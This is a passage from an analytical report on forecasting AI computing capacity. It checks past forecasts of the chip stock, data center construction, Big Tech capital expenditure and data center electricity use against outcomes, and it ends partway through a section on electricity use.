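The October growth rate of 2.5-fold is below January's 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold. That interval was calculated assuming a constant growth rate, and it measured only how precisely the data determined that rate. It did not cover possible changes in the rate, which are what a forecaster most needs to know about.

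### How much inertia the stock has

Suppose the stock is 100, nobody retires any chips, and both the stock and the annual additions to it have been growing 2.5-fold a year. A year ago the stock was 40, so 60% of it is less than a year old. A forecaster who expects the trend to continue predicts a stock of 250 in a year. If additions stay at 60 instead, the stock reaches only 160, which is 36% below the forecast.

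By contrast, less than 5% of a stock growing 5% a year is under a year old, so even if additions stopped completely for a year, it would end up only 5% below the forecast.

| Years of flat additions | Forecast stock | Actual stock | Shortfall | Shortfall if the stock had been growing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 160 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 625 | 220 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9,766 | 400 | 96% | 3% |

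Because chips keep improving, additions would stay flat only if spending on chips fell. Epoch AI finds that processing performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at that rate, additions would be 89 in the first year and 133 in the second, relative to a starting stock of 100. The stock would be 24% below the forecast after one year and 48% below after two.

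Retirements would also start to matter if additions stopped growing so fast. If chips last four years and additions grow 2.5-fold a year, only about 3% of all the chips ever sold have reached the end of their lives. If additions instead stayed flat, the stock would stop growing within about four years, because each year's new chips would only replace old ones.

A one-year hindcast, which uses earlier data to forecast a year that has already passed, shows how much the forecast depends on the rule used. The stock at the end of 2024 was about 7 million H100-equivalents, and companies had sold about 5 million of those that year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Nvidia's part of the stock had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

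| Rule applied at the end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2025 (millions) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the stock | 7 | 2.9 |
| Same additions as in 2024 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia's trend since 2019, 2.3-fold a year | 16 | 1.2 |
| Same growth as in 2024, about 4-fold | 28 | 0.7 |

Extending Nvidia's longer trend gave the most accurate forecast, with a skill of about 0.8 relative to a forecast of no change. Repeating the previous year's growth gave too high a forecast, because the surge in sales during 2023 was still raising growth in 2024.

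AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published that year as part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of 1.1. Applying Nvidia's 2.3-fold trend to the same starting point gives nearly 19 million, so the forecast did no better than the trend over those nine months. The stock will reach the predicted 100 million if annual additions double in both 2026 and 2027, about 134 million if they grow 2.5-fold a year, and 46 million if they stay flat.

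### Forecasting from what is already under construction

A forecaster can also look at what companies have started to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long each way of getting more computing capacity takes, from planning to use:

| Way of getting more capacity | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
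| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The equipment for an upgraded chip factory comes largely from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new factory in the United States takes about two and a half to three years, and permits and preparation can add to that. So companies have probably already begun work on any new factory that will supply many chips by 2030.

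Factory construction alone doesn't determine how many AI chips get made, because companies can also upgrade older factories or switch them to AI chips, and the factories that make the processors may not be the constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. A forecaster who followed only the processor factories would have missed both. The number of chips a given supply of memory supports also depends on the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so the memory for 100 H100s is enough for only about 57 H200s.

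Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, which allow forecasts that don't depend on a trend. The largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 (Google's in Papillion, Nebraska) and 760,000 in May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio). From the ten records over that period, Epoch estimates that the size of the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year. When it repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates, the estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

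In June 2026, Epoch projected that Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), would become the largest site in July, and that no other site would be much larger than it until the second half of 2027. The table compares Epoch's projections with the fitted line extended to the same dates.

| Date | Largest site in Epoch's projection | Projection (millions of H100-equivalents) | Trend line (millions) | Projection ÷ trend |
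|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| July 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The two methods' forecasts for July 2027 differ by a factor of 2.6, so the outcome should show which method is better at that horizon. The first part of the projection has held up, since in November 2026 Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. There is little to observe yet for dates much beyond 2028, because the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

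The estimates are uncertain even for sites that are already running. For record-setting sites, Epoch expects its figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity, and within three months of the true opening date, 80% of the time. When the record grows 3.3-fold a year, a three-month error in the date is equivalent to a further factor of 1.35 in capacity. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

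The tracked sites hold only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch estimated their share at 26% in March 2026 and 44% by September. The share rose at least partly because Epoch added more sites to its database, so a forecaster who used the tracked total to measure growth in the world's stock would overestimate it.

### Whether announced sites open on time

In the broadest check so far, half the capacity on SynMax's list of projects from September 2025 opened by the reported date. Successive estimates for a few large sites show that plans can change in either direction.

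In 2025, Epoch noted that the developer Crusoe aimed to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. According to Epoch's June 2026 table, the campus had about half of its planned million H100-equivalents by late May and was due to have the rest in November, which would meet the target. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana now seems likely to grow sooner than Epoch first expected. In 2025 Epoch expected it to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the June 2026 table projects that it will set a record in January 2028. Most of the planned expansion of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin disappeared from Epoch's projections.

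Three well-known sites aren't enough to show how often projects are late, and for Abilene and Hyperion the comparison is mostly between one forecast and a later one. Epoch expects delays to be more common than early openings.

### The years to 2030

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that computing capacity would soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to build. Investors don't know what a thousand-fold expansion would earn, so they are likely to expand about tenfold at a time and wait for evidence of returns before paying for the next step. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time, so the evidence also arrives later. OpenAI's computing capacity was then worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected lengthening lead times to delay it until around 2035.

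The same essay gives several reasons why the effect might be smaller. Investors might find ways to judge returns before a product is on sale, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money. They can also build faster. xAI built Colossus 1, its first large data center, in 122 days, while one to two years is more typical.

OpenAI's growth has not slowed so far. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the company's data centers roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and that the company planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the longest delays should come with projects much larger than any OpenAI had finished by the end of 2025. OpenAI expected to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its growth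 would slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

Forecasters have predicted such limits before, with mixed results. In 2022, superforecasters greatly underestimated the growth in training costs, but the spending ceilings Carey calculated in 2018 have held. Growth can be fast even during a shortage. Packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025, yet the computing capacity sold that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. When inputs are scarce, production can grow only as fast as companies expand their supply, which they did quickly in 2025.

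Cost may slow growth before lead times do. The biggest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, according to Epoch. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, that implies 2.5-fold yearly growth in additions, which matches the recent rate. But at 70% a year, spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Additions therefore look unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy.

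If annual additions to the stock grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and keep growing at that rate, the stock will reach about 2.1 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. With the same growth in 2026 but flat spending afterwards, it will reach about 440 million if chips keep improving as they have. This rough range spans a factor of nearly five, even though neither figure accounts for a major disruption.

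### What would break the trend

The greatest danger is that chip making is concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and most of its advanced factories are there. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of the world's supply at once. With no new chips, the stock in the earlier example would be 60% below the forecast after one year and 84% below after two. The chips already in data centers would keep working, so AI developers would mainly lose growth rather than existing capacity. But if the factories were destroyed, replacing them would take four to five years at Epoch's estimated lead time, which is longer than the period most forecasts of the stock cover.

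Epoch's sales data begin in 2022 and contain nothing of this kind, so error ranges calculated from them don't account for the risk. A forecaster has to add it separately.

A fall in demand could affect the stock sooner than a shortage of factories could, because companies buy chips only about half a year ahead and a few buyers own most of the world's capacity. New export rules could also reduce sales, but if demand exceeds supply, other countries will buy much of what one country can't.

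The stock could also grow faster than the trend, as it did in 2023. If additions grew 6-fold in a year again, the stock in the example would reach 460 instead of 250.

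## Investment in AI data centers

Outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips exist, but the largest buyers report their spending publicly. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish their capital expenditure every quarter and usually tell investors how much more they expect to spend. The figures cover each company as a whole, including Amazon's warehouses and trucks, but most of the money now goes into data centers and the equipment inside them.

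### Forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026

The four companies' combined spending was $155 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), one of a series of reviews by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the 2025 total at $416 billion. For 2026, Fitzgerald adds up the plans the companies gave after their third-quarter results and gets $720 billion to $740 billion (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

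Wall Street analysts expected much less. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that their average forecast implied growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) cites Reuters figures showing that the consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

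The companies' first guidance for 2025 totaled about $320 billion, including Microsoft's $80 billion for a fiscal year that ended in June. For 2026 it totaled about $645 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate of $140 billion for Microsoft, which gave no figure for the calendar year. Angelo (2026), writing in Fortune, put the 2026 total at more than $630 billion.

The table applies the analysts' 20% to Fitzgerald's totals and uses the middle of the October range as the outcome for 2026.

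| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by the four companies | $251 billion | $416 billion | $730 billion (October guidance) |
| Outcome ÷ analysts' consensus | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.5 |
| Outcome ÷ companies' first guidance | no total | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| Outcome ÷ no change | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Outcome ÷ last year's growth repeated | about 1.5 or more | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Repeating the previous year's growth would have beaten both the analysts and the companies in 2025 and 2026, so their skill against that trend is negative in both years. Measured against a forecast of no change, company guidance has a skill of 0.5 for 2025 and 0.8 for 2026, and the analysts' skill is between 0.3 and 0.4 in all three years.

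Extrapolating the trend gave a poor forecast for 2024, because spending had barely grown in 2023. Microsoft's spending rose 45% that year, but Amazon and Meta cut theirs and Google's was about flat, so the total grew by 9% at most. A forecaster who relied on the trend would have missed the start of the boom, then done very well in 2025 and 2026. Those results come from the same boom, so they count as little more than one success.

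The 2026 figure could still rise. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of the year, and that Amazon still expects to spend about $220 billion for the year. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts equipment acquired through finance leases. On Fitzgerald's count, Amazon would reach $220 billion by spending only about $45 billion in the fourth quarter, after nearly $79 billion in the third. If Amazon repeats its third quarter and the others meet their guidance, the four companies will reach about $765 billion, or 1.19 times the first guidance.

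### Why guidance works for a year

A company can predict next year's spending fairly well because it has already committed to much of it. According to Platformonomics, turning money into cloud capacity takes several years, with delays from permits, construction, grid connections and scarce components. Google's spending took more than a year to accelerate noticeably after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The decisions behind the 2024 surge were therefore probably well advanced when analysts were still forecasting 20% growth.

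The commitments have since become very large. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Together these were more than five times its planned capital expenditure for the year, though they run for several years and also cover energy and inventory.

Companies are more likely to exceed their spending commitments than to fall short of them. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent 16% to 28% more in 2025 than the midpoint of their first guidance, and their October plans for 2026 are 10% to 12% above the midpoint of their first guidance for that year. Even as late as October 2024, Amazon's guidance for 2024 was too low, at $75 billion, when it ended up spending $83.9 billion. Scaling up the first guidance for 2026 by the previous year's ratio of 1.29 gives about $830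 billion, which is too high by about as much as the original guidance was too low.

Higher spending doesn't always mean more computers. Meta raised its spending plan in April 2026 partly because component prices were rising, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Spending can also fall short of plans, as when Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because capacity from other companies was arriving late.

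Plans for later years are much easier to change. In late 2024, Microsoft slowed its construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. The companies have so far given few figures for 2027. Alphabet expects spending to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more".

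Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the big cloud companies. If the four companies' spending grows at the same rate as in 2026, it will reach $1.28 trillion, and if it doesn't change, it will be $730 billion.

### Forecasts over several years

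A few older forecasts of AI and data center spending are precise enough to check against actual spending. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI investment could approach $200 billion worldwide by 2025. Fox Business' *Global investment in AI could near $200 billion by 2025* gives lower figures from the same research, rising from $91.9 billion in 2022 to $158.4 billion in 2025.

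Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), a later and broader estimate by Briggs, puts worldwide AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026 and at $1.8 trillion in total since 2022. That leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. If investment doubled each year, which fits the jump to $1 trillion, about $460 billion of it came in 2025. That would be 2.3 times the $200 billion forecast and 2.9 times the lower path.

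The comparison is rough because the 2023 figures start from private investment in AI, while the later estimate consists mostly of capital expenditure above its 2022 level. But the four companies alone spent $261 billion more in 2025 than in 2023, so the forecast was too low under any reasonable definition. A forecast of no change from 2022 would have been too low by a factor of 5, which gives Briggs and Kodnani's forecast a skill of about 0.5.

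The market research firm Dell'Oro Group (2022) predicted that the world would spend $350 billion on data centers in 2026, with spending growing 10% a year. Six months later, it raised the forecast to $377 billion (Lightwave, 2022). Converge Digest gives Dell'Oro's figure for 2024 as $455 billion, so spending passed both forecasts at least two years early. Dell'Oro now expects spending of more than $1 trillion in 2026.

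| Forecast | Made | For | Forecast value | Outcome or latest estimate | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oro, world data centers | February 2022 | 2026 | $350 billion | Over $1 trillion | 2.9 |
| Dell'Oro, revised | August 2022 | 2026 | $377 billion | Over $1 trillion | 2.7 |
| Goldman Sachs, world AI investment | 2023 | 2025 | $200 billion | About $460 billion | 2.3 |
| Dell'Oro, path to 2029 | August 2025 | 2026 | $670 billion | Over $1 trillion | 1.5 |
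| JPMorgan, growth in cloud companies' spending since 2024 | October 2025 | 2026 | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.4 |

The fourth row comes from Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025), which forecast $1.2 trillion of data center spending in 2029. Growth of 21% a year from 2024 implies about $670 billion in 2026, but spending in 2026 is already close to the 2029 figure.

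With less than three months of 2025 left, JPMorgan analysts cited by Fortune (2025) forecast growth of 60% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. The 2025 forecast was nearly right, since spending by the four companies rose 66%. The 2026 forecast was far too low, so knowing how most of 2025 had gone evidently did little to help the analysts predict the next year.

### How OpenAI's projection moved

Even OpenAI can't reliably forecast its own compute spending five years ahead. During 2026, press reports of its projected spending through 2030 went from about $600 billion to about $750 billion and then to $856 billion, a total increase of 43%.

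A modest change in the growth rate can produce such a revision. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the totals cover 2026 to 2030 and spending grows at a constant rate from that level, $600 billion implies growth of 45% a year and $856 billion implies 65%. OpenAI would then spend about $220 billion in 2030 at the lower rate and $370 billion at the higher one, a larger percentage difference than between the totals. At 45% growth, spending through 2028 comes to about $230 billion, close to the $235 billion projection that Muppidi reported in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*.

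Even in the highest projection, investment growth slows sharply. If it continued at the recent pace of about 3-fold a year, investment over the five years would total about $6 trillion.

Anthropic's contracts extend further into the future but are a weaker guide to total spending. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. That $100 billion would cover two and a half years of Anthropic's compute spending across all suppliers at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

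Projections for the whole industry depend just as heavily on the growth rate. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will need about $7.6 trillion of investment in compute, data centers and power from 2026 to 2031. If investment is $1 trillion in the first year, it has to grow only about 9% a year to reach that total. If it grew 70% a year, the total would be $33 trillion.

### When spending passes cash flow

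Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for data centers from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their combined operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year, while their cash capital expenditure was growing about 70%. If these trends continue, capital expenditure will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

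Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed it by about one quarter. Epoch presents the result as an extrapolation and doesn't model how AI spending might raise future cash flow.

If the same trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow at Amazon in mid-2026, Alphabet in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year after that. Fitzgerald reports that quarterly free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. That was two quarters earlier than the trends implied for Alphabet and a year earlier for Meta, though one quarter can mislead. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came in a quarter when it also paid a European fine and bought inventory for chip sales.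 Over twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion left, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

If both trends continued, the ratio of spending to cash flow would rise 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). The table starts from the four companies' operating cash flow of $580 billion in 2025 and their latest guidance for 2026. Its last column applies the same 70% growth to Goldman Sachs' estimate of $581 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026, and assumes the economy grows 5% a year in dollars.

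| Year | Cash flow at +23% (billions) | Spending at +70% (billions) | Shortfall (billions) | US AI investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $710 | $730 | $20 | 1.8% |
| 2027 | $880 | $1,240 | $360 | 2.9% |
| 2028 | $1,080 | $2,110 | $1,030 | 4.7% |
| 2029 | $1,330 | $3,590 | $2,260 | 7.6% |

Borrowing could probably cover the cash shortfall in 2027, which Bank of America expects to be about $163 billion. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, or about $290 billion at an annual rate. Companies can also sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The shortfall for 2028 would be three and a half times the current annual rate of bond sales, and the one for 2029 nearly eight times.

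The size of the economy sets a looser limit. Goldman Sachs finds that investment in earlier technologies of comparable importance peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. Total US AI investment already exceeds 1% of GDP, the cap Cotra placed on spending for a single training run. At its present growth rate, it would pass 5% between 2028 and 2029, and at 40% a year it would pass 5% around 2030. Goldman Sachs expects it to reach only 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, which implies that annual growth in investment will drop below 20% within two years.

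The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the cost of the largest training system is rising 2.35-fold a year and would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It calls $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion unlikely unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. A commenter objects that if spending stalled, chip makers would have to accept lower profit margins, which would make compute cheaper. The reply is that margins could fall this way only once, and the gain in compute would equal less than three years of growth at the slower rate.

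### Who carries the risk

Investors have been willing to lend against revenue that AI companies don't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic. The company announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion that is unprotected is repaid last and carries 8.5%. Google gives similar support to the rent on five data centers, whose developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion.

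Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, which seems right for the next year or two. The guarantees from Broadcom and Google are less reassuring in a downturn, because both companies profit when AI developers expand. A collapse in demand would cut their sales just as they had to pay out on the guarantees.

These structures also make capital expenditure a less complete measure of the build-out. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Rent counts as an operating cost, so tracking only the four companies' capital expenditure will miss a growing part of the investment.

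### Revenue and the case for more growth

Rising customer spending supports the case for continued growth in investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's grew even faster and had passed $47 billion by May. In the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48% and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

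Some of this demand depends on investment from the companies that meet it. In one deal, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion. Even 40% growth in cloud revenue is well below the 70% growth in spending.

To keep the returns that investors were used to, the companies would need annual profits of more than $1 trillion, over twice the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026. This calculation by Goldman Sachs' Snider, which Fortune (2026) cited in January 2026, assumed average spending of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the three-year average will be about $715 billion, and the required profit will rise in proportion to more than $1.4 trillion. Investors are paying attention to the profits this spending requires. Alphabet's shares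 fell almost 13% in a day in October, even though its cloud business was growing fast.

Goldman Sachs tries to spot a slowdown in AI investment early by watching imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, surveys of purchasing managers, memory prices and the price of renting AI chips. In August 2026, all its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022. That supports a forecast of growth over the next few quarters. But AI investment hasn't fallen since 2022, so nobody knows whether these indicators would predict a fall.

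### The telecommunications boom of 1996 to 2002

Telecommunications companies went through a similar boom after the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened their markets to more competition. They laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That claim came largely from the carrier WorldCom, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than 12-fold a year, almost the same rate as the trend in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018.

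Traffic had briefly grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996. But by 1998, the AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko had found that it was doubling only about once a year. After four years, a forecast based on the faster rate would be about 1,500 times too high.

US telecom carriers' annual capital spending more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, to over $100 billion. It then fell by roughly half in about two years, and WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002. Goldman Sachs calculates that the peak, as a share of the economy, was equivalent to about $700 billion of spending by the four big cloud companies in 2026. They are now passing that level.

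Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout the telecom crash, but carriers already had far more fiber than they needed, and better optical equipment let each strand carry more. Rising use of AI therefore doesn't guarantee rising investment, especially if companies have built ahead of demand or find ways to serve more customers with the same chips.

Most of the cloud companies are in a stronger financial position than the carriers were, because they have large profits from other businesses, but Oracle's position looks more like the carriers'. The Next Web reports that Oracle's capital expenditure reached 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, and that its credit rating is one notch above junk. The guarantees from Broadcom and Google resemble the loans that equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel made to carriers, many of which couldn't repay.

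If the four companies' spending peaked at $730 billion in 2026 and then halved in two years, it would be $365 billion in 2028. A forecast of no change from 2026 would give a ratio of actual to forecast spending of 0.5. A forecast of 70% growth a year, the rule that has worked best recently, would be $2.1 trillion, giving a ratio of 0.17.

If chips kept improving, they would offset at least part of a fall in spending. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year. At that rate, half of 2026's spending would buy about 1.1 times as much new computing capacity in 2028 as the full amount bought in 2026.

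## Electricity use by data centers

Forecasts of computers' electricity use go back further than forecasts of most other drivers of AI progress, and several can now be compared with actual use. Some forecasts were too high and others too low. Analysts measure annual use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 TWh.

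### The 1999 forecast for the internet

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity. Including computers that weren't connected to the internet raised the share to 13%, and they thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the argument that followed. Mills, whose study had a sponsor backed by the coal industry, estimated current use by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by their power and hours of use. The article gave no calculation for the growth to 50%. Huber and Mills also wrote that web traffic was doubling every three months, which is close to the false claim that misled the telecom carriers.

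In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999), Jonathan Koomey and four colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, checked the starting figure. They went through Mills's fuller report item by item and cut his total of 295 TWh by a factor of about eight.

| Category | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each with cooling, instead of 250 |
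| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites as servers, but one server hosts several sites |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Based on a phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each instead of 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | Same, and seven hours of internet use a week instead of 12 |

The corrected figure for PCs was still on the high side. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2001) reports that a PC and monitor in active use measured 135 watts. Mills had defended his model with a 1995 federal survey, which he said put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national electricity supply. But the laboratory later found that all office equipment used about 2%, as described in *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. A separate study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little supported that finding, according to Koomey's *Wild claims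 about electricity used by computers that just won't die*.

The 1999 memo tested only Mills's estimate of current use, not his forecast. By 2010 data centers used just under 2% of US electricity. If office equipment had kept its 2% share, the two together would have used about 4%, and if that share had doubled, about 6%. The ratio of outcome to forecast is therefore around 0.1. A forecast of no change from his inflated 13% estimate would have been closer, with a ratio of 0.3 to 0.5.

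In 1995 the laboratory, which had measured the power use of office equipment, forecast how much electricity such equipment would use in commercial buildings in 2000. Actual use was within 15% of the forecast, despite the internet boom that misled Huber and Mills. The laboratory attributed the difference to more people leaving computers and printers on at night.

### A forecast based on data traffic

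In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Huawei researchers Andrae and Edler forecast data center electricity use through 2030. The International Institute of Refrigeration summarizes their results in *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Andrae and Edler expected data center traffic to grow about 25% a year, too fast for efficiency improvements to offset. In their middle scenario, data centers would use 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5% of the world's electricity. Across the scenarios, the share ranged from 3% to 13%.

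Data centers' electricity use had barely grown for years. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and his coauthors estimated the world total from equipment data instead of extrapolating from data traffic. According to Data Center Knowledge, they found that data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010. A smooth path from 2010 to Andrae and Edler's middle scenario would have reached about 580 TWh by 2018, nearly three times as much. DatacenterDynamics reports that Andrae came to think the old figures were too high and revised them down, but people kept quoting the old ones.

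Andrae and Edler's forecast now looks less wrong than it did in 2020. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 945 TWh for 2030, 0.32 times their middle scenario. If that projection is right, an estimate of no change from the roughly 200 TWh of 2015 would be too low by a factor of 4.7, and their forecast would have a skill of about 0.26. Much of that skill would be due to AI, which their calculation from general traffic growth did not include.

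### The flat years in the United States

Growth in electricity use by American data centers slowed between 2000 and 2014. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2016 that their use grew nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and about 4% from 2010 to 2014. A forecast that assumed the 2000–2005 growth rate would continue would have overestimated use in 2010 by about half.

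The laboratory's 2016 forecast for 2020 was 73 TWh, up 4% from an estimated 70 TWh in 2014. Using a bottom-up method, analysts started from server shipments, estimated how many servers were still running, multiplied that number by their power draw and operating hours, then added storage, network equipment and cooling. But this detailed model predicted almost the same growth as in the previous few years, so it was essentially no more accurate than extending the trend.

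*2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that data centers already used about 76 TWh in 2018. This seems close to the forecast for 2020 only because the forecast started from too high a figure. The laboratory has since lowered its 2014 estimate from 70 to 58 TWh, so use had grown about 31% in four years instead of the expected 4% in six. Steady growth from the 2018 figure to the 176 TWh of 2023 would put 2020 use at about 106 TWh, but growth was accelerating, so the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Actual use in 2020 was between 1.04 and 1.45 times the forecast, and the laboratory's later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are above every scenario it published in 2016.

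Shehabi and colleagues attribute the forecasting error to the rise of AI, which the earlier scenarios left out. AI can't fully explain the error in the early years, because by their own figures AI servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017, while total use rose by about 16 TWh from 2016 to 2018. Between 2014 and 2023, electricity use by conventional servers rose from about 30 to nearly 60 TWh, while use by AI servers rose from almost nothing to more than 40 TWh. AI servers therefore account for more than half, but far from all, of the growth in server electricity use over that period.

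### Two trends that nearly cancel

The forecasts failed in opposite directions because electricity use is a product of two fast-moving quantities:

electricity use = computing work × electricity per unit of work

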